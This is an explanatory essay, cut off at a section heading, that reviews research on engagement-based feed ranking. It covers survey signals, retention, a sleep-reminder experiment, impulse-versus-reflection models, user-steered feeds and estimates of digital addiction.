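Imagine two videos competing for the top place in someone's feed. One is a tutorial on mending a bicycle, which she has a 0.3 chance of finishing and a 0.01 chance of commenting on. The other shows a quarrel in a car park, for which her chances are 0.5 and 0.10. If finishing has a weight of 1 and commenting a weight of 10, the quarrel wins:

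tutorial: (1 × 0.3) + (10 × 0.01) = 0.4

quarrel: (1 × 0.5) + (10 × 0.10) = 1.5

She probably won't comment on either video, but comments account for 0.9 of the quarrel video's lead of 1.1 because the company gives them so much weight. Real weights can be more lopsided. Twitter published some of its code in 2023, and *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports one reading of it. On that reading, a predicted reply counted the same as 27 retweets and a like counted half as much as a retweet, so a reply was worth 54 likes.

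Now suppose the company also predicts whether she would say, if asked, that each video was worth her time. The prediction is 0.8 for the tutorial and 0.3 for the quarrel, and the company gives it a weight of 3:

tutorial: 0.4 + (3 × 0.8) = 2.8

quarrel: 1.5 + (3 × 0.3) = 2.4

The tutorial now wins, but it would have lost with a new weight below 2.2. A company can therefore truthfully say that it uses survey answers in its ranking even if they hardly change what anyone sees.

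Weights are hard to choose well. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day-long workshop of academics and staff from seven large platforms. Platforms often want the weights that would keep the most users in the long run. Finding them by experiment takes many large, long trials, so in practice a platform can test only a few combinations. It could instead look for patterns in ordinary use, but people who comment a lot, for example, differ from other users in ways that are hard to adjust for.

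Another difficulty is that the model only gets data about posts the feed shows. If a user's feed almost never includes celebrity videos, the model has little evidence of whether she would enjoy them, and the feed may keep leaving them out. Some platforms mix in a few random posts for this reason.

### How much personalisation adds to use

Several platforms have kept some users on a feed that mostly shows the newest posts first, to measure the effects of personalised ranking. Cunningham and colleagues collect the public results. Twitter users with such a feed saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. In 2020 experiments, a similar feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. These results don't isolate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the companies' normal feeds also use other signals and the newest-first feeds usually keep some quality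 filters.

A newest-first feed still consists largely of posts from accounts that the user chose to follow. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports an experiment that removed even this selection. An Indian platform similar to TikTok replaced the personalised feed with randomly picked posts for 2 million randomly chosen users, while 6 million others kept the usual feed. Over a month, average time on the platform fell by 35% among users with the random feed. The number of posts they viewed fell by only 14%, from 247 to 212, so they also seem to have spent less time on each post.

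Users' total screen time probably fell by less than their time on the platform. Kalra surveyed more than 8,000 of the users and found that those most affected, who had previously seen the most "toxic" posts, spent more time on other apps. "Toxic" here means abusive political posts aimed at India's Muslim minority. The random feed cut the number of these posts that an average user saw by 27%, but users who had seen very few of them now saw about 13 a month rather than 10. The personalised feed had been keeping out material that those users showed little interest in.

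In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching X's algorithmic feed on and off. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic feed or the newest-first feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had been using the newest-first feed, switching to the algorithm raised a survey measure of engagement by 0.14σ. Among those already on the algorithm, switching it off lowered engagement by 0.06σ, which could easily be chance. Both estimates are imprecise and the true effects could be the same size, so the results don't show that the algorithm's effect on use is hard to reverse, though people did keep following accounts it had introduced them to.

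Personalisation seems to increase engagement even on Netflix, which earns most of its money from subscriptions and doesn't have an endless feed. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) modelled how two million American subscribers chose among about 7,000 films and programmes. They estimated that switching to random recommendations would reduce engagement by 16%, recommending the most popular titles to everybody would reduce it by 12%, and going back to matrix factorisation, the simpler personalisation method Netflix used ten years earlier, would reduce it by 4%.

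These figures are the model's estimates, not experimental results. The researchers checked the model against an experiment that made some categories of title more or less prominent. The model's predictions about which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with what happened. This makes the model more credible but doesn't directly test the 16% figure.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a Netflix experiment that covered more than 8.5 million people. In early 2025, the company froze the recommender for one group of subscribers for 60 days while it kept improving the version that others used. The improvements raised total viewing, mainly by directing people away from the biggest hits and towards moderately popular titles.

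Aridor and colleagues also put the share of Netflix viewing that comes from recommendations at about 80%. Viewing would fall by much less than that if the recommendations got much worse, since most people would find something else to watch. The recommender also tends to pick titles that the user was fairly likely to watch anyway. Zielnicki and colleagues compared the chance that a user watches a title recommended to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. Users' existing tastes accounted for 51% of the gap. Another 42% came from choosing people on whom a recommendation has an unusually large effect, and only 7% came from the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone.

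Zielnicki and colleagues do not say precisely how much viewers gain from this. More viewing could mean that people waste less time looking for a film, or that they stay up for another episode they would rather have skipped.

### A sleep reminder that raised late-night use

The Chinese platform that Luo and colleagues studied has more than 400 million daily users. A typical user spends about 1.8 hours a day on it and gets about 400 videos, of which they watch 120 for at least five seconds. In spring 2022 the company asked 28 celebrities to record short clips telling viewers, as if talking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep. The company promoted the campaign as an act of social responsibility and also used it to study its ranking system.

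The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May. For a randomly chosen 10% of users, the company changed the score of the reminder clips between 1 and 5 a.m.:

score = usual score + b

The boost was a fixed amount that the company has not disclosed. It made a reminder clip more likely to reach a user's feed but didn't guarantee it, and it stopped once the user had received one. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from the boosted group and 100,000 from the rest. About 18.5% of the boosted users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others, who could still get one through the ordinary ranking.

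People in the boosted group used the app 14.75% more between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group did, and 2.18% more overall. Most of them never received a reminder, so these averages understate the effect on those who did. For people who saw a reminder only because of the boost, Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93%. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign, and total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks.

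Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender information it would otherwise have lacked. Before the campaign, the recommender underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos, so it rarely recommended them and collected little evidence that could correct the mistake. The campaign then showed users a famous actor telling them to go to bed, in place of the video they would normally have seen. If they watched to the end, the recommender gained evidence that they liked watching famous actors. After its next update, it showed them more videos of related kinds, and they stayed up to watch. Luo and colleagues call this "forced exploration".

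Several of their findings fit this explanation. The boosted group's feeds shifted towards games, anime, sport and celebrity entertainment, and away from books, cars and farming. The categories that gained most tended to be those already common in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos. If the novelty of the clips had caused the increase, it should have faded soon after the clips stopped. The campaign also had no effect on people who never opened the app at night, or on time spent watching live streams, which the short-video ranking does not control. If the reminders had made people like the app more, live-stream viewing would probably have risen too.

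This explanation is still an inference from what appeared in people's feeds, since the researchers did not observe the update inside the model. The mix of videos also changed very little during the campaign, with games rising from 3.92% to about 4.07% of recommended videos and celebrity entertainment from 2.03% to 2.06%. Shifts this small could hardly have kept many people awake by themselves. Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender also got better at picking videos within each category, because users played a larger share of the videos they were offered in almost all of them. But users would also have played a larger share if the campaign had made them keener on short videos for some other reason, which the researchers accept they can't fully rule out.

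The researchers also expected the largest changes among people whose feeds had contained a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the recommender had the most to learn about them. The estimates were consistent with this, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant. Random assignment makes it fairly certain that the campaign raised late-night use, but the proposed cause, though plausible, is less certain.

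If the explanation is right, a company that wants people to sleep could avoid this result by excluding responses to the reminders from the data it uses for updates. Luo and colleagues point out that the company may be tempted to do the opposite, since such a campaign is also a good way to discover what else will hold people's attention.

### Quality ratings, surveys and retention

Companies more often pursue other goals by adding terms to the score, as in the example of the bicycle tutorial. One such term is a quality rating, which is the same for every viewer. It may come from paid raters, a model trained on their judgements, or a simple rule. For example, Facebook has used a "click gap" signal based partly on how much traffic a website gets from elsewhere.

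Using quality ratings to rank a feed can reduce engagement at first and increase it later. When YouTube lowered the scores of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for a random group of users, mainly those against clickbait and pages full of adverts. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users saw about 0.4% more posts after a month but were less active than others after two years. Companies usually test changes for only a week or two, which would have led to the wrong conclusion in both cases.

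We should be careful about generalising from two cases that happen to be public. Both also concern material that is widely disliked, whereas a quality rating that favoured demanding documentaries might lose viewers permanently. Quality is also hard to define. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop, notes that ideas such as credibility and diversity have proved hard to quantify, partly because journalists disagree about them. Some platforms avoid the problem by favouring items that appeal to people who usually disagree with one another. An internal Facebook study found that comments with politically mixed support tended to be better. But this approach probably works less well for specialised items, such as a video about cello bowing that only cellists will watch.

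Platforms can use surveys to ask users what they think of posts. In the 1990s, GroupLens, one of the first recommenders, asked people to rate posts with a single keystroke. Designers moved to clicks and similar signals because too few people would rate things. Platforms now ask a small sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" and train a model to predict how everyone else would answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were using such surveys.

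The predictions are often poor. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. When a model has little information, its predictions tend to cluster around the average. If the model in the earlier example predicted 0.6 for the tutorial and 0.5 for the quarrel, instead of 0.8 and 0.3, the quarrel would win again, by 3.0 to 2.2 with the same weight of 3. The survey would no longer help the user, even though her opinion hadn't changed.

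Survey answers can also mislead. People who respond to surveys are not typical users, and asking too often makes everyone less willing to answer. Wording matters a great deal, because "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" get different answers. On five-point scales most people choose 4 or 5, so asking whether something was "worth your time" does little to separate good content from very good content. YouTube has tried to address this with a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

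Surveys can still change what people see. When Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. Whether this reduces engagement is less clear. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with higher long-term retention, but others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence.

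Retention is whether people keep coming back, rather than how much they do on each visit. In 2012 YouTube began ranking for watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell in the short term, but the company said retention rose. Because retention takes months to measure, platforms look for quicker signs of it. Workshop participants thought that actions that take effort or show intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, were usually more valuable than a quick like. Ranking for retention may reduce the time spent per visit, but a company would accept that only if it expected more visits in return. People can return out of habit or because their last visit was worthwhile, and models of impulse and reflection are designed to distinguish the two.

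Companies could also leave more of the choice to users, but few people use the controls, at most a few per cent according to participants at both workshops. Defaults matter far more. According to an internal document from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, only 0.72% of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts when they had to turn the setting on. When it was on by default, 35% left it on. The few people who do use controls provide useful information. Facebook trained a model on actions such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, and used its predictions in the ranking. Ratings of posts as "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content became 8 to 10% less common. However, organised groups can manipulate such signals by reporting or hiding posts to bury them.

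### What companies say they optimise

As Cunningham and colleagues point out, the common criticism that platforms maximise engagement can mean several things. A company has overall goals, such as revenue or the number of daily users, and its teams have goals for the next six to twelve months. Teams test a feature for a week or two before launching it, and the ranking formula has its own weights. Managers might want satisfied users and still reject every change that reduces clicks in a two-week test.

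X is the most explicit about its formula. It released new code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The accompanying description defines the final score as "a weighted combination" of predicted engagements, and xAI kept that wording after an update in May. Luo and colleagues describe total engagement as the Chinese platform's central business metric. Netflix's researchers treat engagement and variety of viewing as good proxies for long-term satisfaction and retention, though Aridor and colleagues add that the measures in their study are not the company's core product metrics.

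Other companies have described broader aims, although the statements that Cunningham and colleagues collect date from 2023 or earlier. YouTube said it predicted survey answers for all its users, and Facebook said it predicted whether posts would be "worth your time". Instagram asked people whether short videos were entertaining or funny, and LinkedIn favoured posts that shared knowledge and advice. These statements list the signals but not their weights, so an outsider can't tell whether the tutorial or the quarrel would rank higher.

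### Feeds that users steer

People might use controls more if they could describe what they wanted in ordinary words. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *BONSAI*, built a system that lets users of the social network Bluesky do this. A language model turns a user's description of a feed into a list of sources and a set of preferences, which the user can edit. It then scores each post from those sources for relevance, from 0 to 10, and removes any post that scores 0. The user decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the ranking. Engagement can still affect the ranking, because Bonsai measures popularity by likes, reposts and replies, but this is other people's engagement and the user can reduce its weight.

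Fifteen people tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and made 36 feeds. One asked for a feed without "outrage-farming content", and another wanted posts about developing video games rather than about games in general. Some were relieved that liking a post no longer changed what they saw next. Annotators compared a sample of posts with the users' instructions and judged that 70% were relevant and that Bonsai should have excluded 7%.

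Some of the failures came from the software, which had no location data and so couldn't supply posts by local people. Others happened because participants struggled to say what they wanted. One couldn't describe his sense of humour. Another wanted to see less about a war that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write that down when other people had to live through it. Four of the 15 participants put a lot of work into their feeds and thought it worthwhile, and five were content with the first version after minor changes. The other six found their first feed fell short, and either gave up on it or started another.

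All the participants were regular users of Bluesky, which attracts people who like to customise things, and all but one were academics. The general public would probably put less effort into customising. El Malki and colleagues did not measure whether people spent more or less time on Bluesky as a result, so the effect on engagement is unknown.

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, asked people for their values instead of a description, using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19, which includes caring, achievement, tradition and pleasure. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the user weights each value between −1 and 1. The post's score is again a weighted sum. If someone gives caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −0.5, a post rated 4 for caring and 2 for power scores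 (1 × 4) − (0.5 × 2) = 3.

In the first of two experiments, 141 people compared two versions of their own X feed side by side, one ranked by X and one that favoured a single value they had rated highly in a questionnaire. They correctly identified the second 76% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 90% for caring, but no better than chance for respect, in the sense of not upsetting people. In the second experiment, 250 people used sliders to set the weights given to values themselves. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed more. People may therefore have trouble checking whether a feed with many settings matches what they asked for.

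The order of posts in the new feeds bore almost no relation to X's order. X's version gave most prominence to pleasure and novelty, and personal values appeared more strongly than social ones. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current ranking does not reflect the values people want to see. That may be too strong, because participants chose values for a short exercise, and the researchers did not test whether they would prefer to keep using the new feeds. The language model would also probably score a post that praises kindness higher than a nurse's dry account of a night shift, although someone who values caring might learn more about it from the nurse's account.

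Neither experiment measured how ranking by values would affect engagement. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention earlier work in which moving anti-democratic posts down the feed did not measurably reduce engagement, but that change affected only one type of content. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested alternative rankings on people's real feeds, which is a better way to find out how they affect use. The value-based feeds also only reordered a few hundred posts from each person's "For You" page. If X's own ranking had already left out a thoughtful post because it predicted nobody would click on it, no slider setting could bring it back.

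## Why engagement can differ from what users value

A company that ranks a feed by clicks and watch time can say it gives people what they want if their behaviour shows what they want. Economists call this assumption revealed preference. Engineers rely on it because behaviour is much easier to record than opinions. The assumption is often true. Someone who finishes a video about baking bread and looks for another probably likes such videos.

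*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would have been fine.

In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that behavioural data mostly record people's quick, emotional reactions. These reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so software trained to predict behaviour learns more about the reactions. Behaviour can mislead even when nobody acts on impulse. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, in which people listened to unknown songs ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that happened to do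 well early on moved up the list and gained more downloads. A song's quality predicted its popularity poorly, and its popularity varied widely between groups that had started out the same.

### Longer sessions that leave people worse off

Kleinberg and colleagues treat a user as two decision-makers, an impulsive system 1 that reacts only to the item on the screen and a reflective system 2 that considers whether the whole visit is worthwhile. Suppose the woman who watches short videos after a late shift opens her app. Each video she is interested in is worth v to her on average, but she could have spent the time on something else, worth W. After each video there is a chance q that she is still interested. Once her interest runs out she would like to stop, but each video still has a chance p of drawing her into another. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness.

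On average she watches n = 1/(1 − q) videos that she wants to watch, followed by m = p/(1 − p) that she doesn't. She gains v − W from each wanted video and loses W on each unwanted one:

session length = n + m

utility = (v − W)n − Wm

Utility here is the net benefit of the visit as system 2 judges it. The company can observe session length but not utility. The table shows how different changes to the videos affect both when W is 1.

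| Videos | v | Wanted (n) | Unwanted (m) | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer (q rises from 0.8 to 0.875) | 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop watching (p rises from 0 to 0.75) | 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Harder still to stop watching (p rises to 5/6) | 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Padded out (q rises to 0.9, v falls to 1.4) | 1.4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4 |

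The company would see the user's sessions grow from five videos to eight whether it made the videos interesting for longer or only made them harder to stop watching. The first change would raise her utility to 8, while the second would lower it to 2.

More generally, suppose a change to the videos alters n by Δn and m by Δm and leaves v as it was. It raises engagement and lowers utility when

Δn + Δm > 0 and WΔm > (v − W)Δn.

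If each wanted video is worth 2 to the user (v = 2) and watching any video means giving up something worth 1 (W = 1), any change that adds more unwanted videos than wanted ones leaves her worse off. If each wanted video were worth 5, she could watch four extra unwanted videos for every extra wanted one and be no worse off. A higher W also increases her loss from each unwanted video.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish than the best content or hold the user's interest for longer while offering less per item. Padded-out videos do the latter. If a company spreads a bicycle repair over ten clips when five would do, a user who wants to mend her bicycle will want to watch all ten.

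Videos that are more moreish can also be more valuable. Suppose that the value v rises by 0.08 with every 0.1 increase in moreishness p, starting from the original selection. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, session length and utility both rise from 5 to 6. Beyond that, sessions keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero when she watches about 14 videos at a time. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, choosing the most engaging content is close to the best the company can do for her.

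In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a user knows what a visit will be like on average and stops opening the app once she expects visits to leave her worse off. So if the company only makes its videos harder to stop watching, her sessions are longest just before she quits. The researchers compare this to heavy social media users who suddenly announce that they are deleting their accounts. A company might notice the problem earlier by checking whether visits are getting longer while fewer people visit, or whether many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break.

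The company in this model wants its users to be happy, so engagement and utility can differ even without any intent to exploit users. But the model's users predict their own usage better than many real people do. Someone who always expects to watch for ten minutes and always stays for an hour may keep opening an app that makes her worse off.

### How a tempting item can crowd out a better one

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, model which item people choose, where Kleinberg and colleagues model how long they stay. Each item has some enrichment, meaning its inherent value to that user, and some temptation, meaning its immediate appeal. The user compares the recommended items and one outside activity by a choice score, and picks whichever scores highest:

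choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and varies from person to person. Imagine a user who gives the two equal weight, so that λ is 0.5. Item A has enrichment 6 and temptation 2, item B has enrichment 2 and temptation 8, and the outside activity has enrichment 5 and temptation 0:

A: (0.5 × 6) + (0.5 × 2) = 4

B: (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 8) = 5

outside activity: (0.5 × 5) + (0.5 × 0) = 2.5

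The user picks B and gets 2 units of enrichment. If the platform had not shown B, the user would have picked A and got 6, so showing B reduces the user's enrichment by 4 units. With an empty screen, the user would have got 5 from the outside activity. If people always chose what was best for them, an extra recommendation could do no harm beyond the time it took to look at it.

A less enriching recommendation can be better for the user if it keeps them from a worse outside activity. If that activity is online gambling, with enrichment 0 and temptation 9, its score of 4.5 is higher than A's and lower than B's. When the platform recommends only A, the user gambles and gets no enrichment, so B is now the better recommendation.

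Anwar and colleagues prove that if the platform knows all the scores but not which outside activity is available at the time, it should recommend the item that leads to the most enrichment on average. This average includes enrichment from the outside activity when the user would choose that instead. If the outside activity is the original one with probability x and gambling otherwise, recommending A gives average enrichment of 6x and recommending B gives 2, so the platform should recommend A if x is more than a third.

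One of the three researchers had this problem with the first DVD they ordered from Netflix, *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long. The researcher returned it unwatched after four months and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight.

Asking people to rate items helps less than one might expect, because ratings may also partly reflect temptation. Anwar and colleagues assume only that people give enrichment more weight when rating than when choosing. If λ, the weight on enrichment, rises from 0.5 when choosing to 0.75 when rating, the user rates A above B, 5 to 3.5. If it rises only to 0.55, the user still rates B above A, 4.7 to 4.2.

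In simulations with 1,000 artificial users, this method produced more enrichment than four simpler ones. When the outside activities were more tempting and less enriching than the platform's items, even ranking by clicks did better than ranking by enrichment alone, because it kept people away from those activities. Anwar and colleagues also used real MovieLens film ratings, but they had to simulate which recommendations people had seen and assume that temptation did not affect the ratings. These tests show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but it is less certain that they do. The model also suits a page of films better than a feed of short videos, where people start watching almost anything the app shows them.

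### How far ahead users must plan

A user who dislikes her recommendations could try to change them by refusing what she doesn't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when this is worth the effort. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but also loves a singer whose songs are distracting. Deliberate thinking (system 2) determines whether she starts listening, and impulse (system 1) determines for how long. People play the singer's songs for longer than calm music, so a service that maximises listening time tends to recommend that singer.

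Suppose that calm music is worth b to her in each round of listening and the singer's songs are worth a smaller amount, a. If she accepts the songs, she gets a in every round. If she refuses, she gets nothing in this round, but the service learns what she wants and she gets b from then on. Over T rounds she therefore compares aT with b(T − 1), and refusing is worthwhile only if she looks ahead more than

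b ÷ (b − a) rounds.

If calm music is worth 10 to the listener and the singer's songs are worth 5, she has to look more than 2 rounds ahead to steer the service away from the songs. If the songs are worth 9, she has to look more than 10 rounds ahead. A listener who doesn't plan that far ahead keeps accepting the songs, and the service keeps offering them. A distraction is therefore hardest to get rid of when it is nearly as good as what she wants, though she also loses less by accepting it. This threshold applies when other users' habits have made the songs the default. If enough listeners wanted calm music, steering the service would take little or no planning.

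Shirali finds that a button for showing disinterest would help, even if pressing it took a little effort, because the listener could make her wishes known without giving up listening altogether. The number of rounds then falls to

(b − ra + c) ÷ (b − a),

where c is the cost of pressing the button and r is the time people spend on calm music as a fraction of the time they spend on the singer's songs. If b is 10, a is 8, r is 0.5 and c is 1, the threshold falls from 5 rounds to 3.5. The X in the corner of a Facebook post is a button of roughly this kind.

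These thresholds are probably too low for real services. Shirali assumes that listeners know what each kind of music is worth to them and that the service interprets refusals correctly. But a listener might skip a song because the phone rang, so the service would need several refusals before changing its recommendations.

### Inferring value from return visits

If what people do during a visit is a poor guide to its value, their later visits might be a better one. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, suggest that a visit spent on tempting material makes people likely to return soon, while a useful visit makes them somewhat more likely to return for a long time afterwards. They represent this with a Hawkes process, a type of model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. A user's rate of return is a base rate plus a contribution from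 every earlier visit, which after t days is

a₁b₁e^(−b₁t) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂t).

The first term is the effect of impulse and the second is the effect of utility. Each a is the average number of extra visits produced directly, and each b is how fast the effect fades. The effect of impulse fades faster, so b₁ is larger than b₂.

Suppose a user spends one visit entirely on celebrity gossip, with a₁ = 0.5 and b₁ = 2, and another on useful recipes, with a₂ = 0.5 and b₂ = 0.2. Each leads to half an extra visit on average, so the two would score equally on a simple count of return visits. But the effect of the gossip fades faster. Just after the visit, the gossip raises the rate of return visits by 1 a day and the recipes raise it by 0.1. Three days later, the gossip raises it by about 0.002 and the recipes by about 0.055.

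Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a platform with enough data on visits could separate the two effects and then recommend items for their utility. In tests on artificial data, this gave users much more utility than recommending for engagement did. However, they generated the data under the same assumptions, and they did not model long-term addiction, in which people might keep returning whatever their visits were like.

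Actual return visits are also hard to interpret. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) proposes ranking items by the chance that a user will save them and come back to them. It notes that someone who returns for a completely different purpose is not returning because of what they did last time. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looks for behaviour during a visit that predicts whether the user will return. Saving items and engaging closely with varied material predicted a return, but the association between several shallower signals and returning reversed once the researchers accounted for how much people had seen. Both papers aim to increase retention, which benefits users only to the extent that they come back for good reasons.

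### How much use people would rather avoid

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports an experiment that estimated how much social media use people would choose to do without. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook adverts and recorded their screen time with an app on their Android phones. The study counted Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers as social media. At the start, about 40% of participants wanted to cut their phone use by more than a fifth, but about 42% did not want to change it.

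The researchers use "addiction" as economists do, to mean a combination of habit formation (using something now makes people use it more later) and self-control problems (people plan to use something less and then don't). This is not a medical diagnosis, and psychiatry's standard manual does not list social media addiction as a disorder.

To measure habit formation, Allcott and colleagues offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their social media use. Over three weeks, this group used social media 56 minutes a day (39%) less than the control group. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they still used it 12 minutes a day less.

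To measure self-control problems, the researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app, which took effect the next day. Some could override a limit immediately, while others had to wait for up to 20 minutes or could not override it at all. Using the tool was optional, but 89% did, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three more weeks, which suggests that people sometimes use social media more than they want to.

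The researchers then used these results in an economic model to estimate that participants would use social media 31% (48 minutes a day) less if they had no self-control problems. This is the source of the claim that about a third of social media use is due to digital addiction. The estimate is more than twice the reduction that the limits produced, so it depends on the model as well as the experiment. But the reduction from the limits probably understates the problem, because participants tended to underestimate how much they would use their phones and may have set their limits too loosely.

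The effect also varied widely around the average of 48 minutes. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were not typical of American adults, although adjusting for this raised the estimate. Short videos have become much more popular since 2020, so the share could be quite different now.

The results on habit formation make it harder to infer value from return visits. Three weeks of lighter use still made a difference six weeks later, which suggests that habits can fade slowly. The method that Agarwal and colleagues propose would attribute a slow-fading effect to utility, although some of it may be habit. This objection is not conclusive, because habits can also reflect learning that benefits the user, as Allcott and colleagues point out.

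### What Twitter users said they wanted

People might also want different items in their feed, regardless of how they feel about the time they spend on it. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

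The tweets Twitter chose scored slightly higher than the newest tweets overall (by 0.06σ), but its political choices scored 0.18σ lower. Those political tweets expressed much more anger (by 0.75σ) and made readers angrier (by 0.37σ). Across all tweets, readers reported slightly more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness and anger, when they read Twitter's choices. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back.

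Users slightly preferred Twitter's choices overall, which suggests that a company can learn something about what people want from engagement. But the ranking also keeps people on the site longer than a newest-first feed does, and for political tweets at least, it seems to have held their attention with tweets they would rather not have seen.

Milli and colleagues also built an alternative feed from users' answers, choosing the ten tweets each person most wanted to see more of from a pool of about 20. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It also contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than Twitter's feed did, but about as much towards the other side.

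The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study covered only one point in time. The pool of tweets was also very small, and about half of it came from Twitter's ranking. With more tweets, the researchers might have found polite ones from the other political side that people were happy to read.

### Whether reflective answers are a better guide

These political results complicate the view that engagement reflects people's impulses and surveys reflect their better judgement. Milli and colleagues contrast them with a study of Facebook by Amanda Agan and others, in which ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group than ranking by stated preference did. People may prefer their own political side even after reflection, and a feed that follows that preference could leave them knowing less about their opponents.

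People's answers may also describe the person they would like to be. Someone who orders *Lawrence of Arabia* and leaves it in its envelope for four months has expressed two preferences, and the order may not be the more accurate one. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones. This resembles Parfit's view that global preferences count for more than momentary desires. A hedonist would object that an hour of slapstick can be good for someone who enjoys it, even if she says afterwards that she should have read a book.

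Much engagement also reflects real value. If self-control problems account for 31% of use, people would still choose the other 69% if they had no such problems. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs American users about $20 billion a year. They and other researchers have estimated the net benefit to users of a single platform at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. Some of that benefit may only be relief at not being left out while everyone else stays on the platform, but people can use something more than they would like and still be better off with it.

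Anwar and colleagues reject the claim that recommending for enrichment is paternalistic. They argue that when a user's impulses conflict with their reflective preferences, a platform has to choose which to serve. They suggest letting people choose between a feed ranked for enrichment and one ranked for engagement when they sign up, and expect them to choose enrichment because they would be deciding reflectively. That may be too optimistic, since someone who signs up tired after a late shift could well choose engagement.

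Allcott and colleagues propose a similar test for individual features. They call a feature addictive if people choosing in advance would rather not have it, even though they use it in the moment. A feature is merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time in future. Autoplay and a better selection of videos might each add ten minutes to an evening's viewing, so total watch time would not distinguish them. A company could learn more by asking people in the morning which of the two they wanted switched on that night.

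## Which activities feeds displace and which they encourage

If autoplay adds ten minutes to an evening's viewing, the viewer's loss depends on how she would otherwise have spent that time. Displacement is the difference between what she did and what she would have done, and only the first can be observed. Her diary might show that she watched videos and did not read, but she might not have read without the app either.

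Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't solve this problem, since someone with few friends nearby may scroll because they have nobody to see. Comparing the same people before and after a change can also mislead. *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that a control group's Facebook use rose by about 10 minutes a day once the experiment began, although nobody had asked its members to change anything. Randomised experiments avoid both problems by comparing similar groups over the same weeks.

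### Four weeks without Facebook

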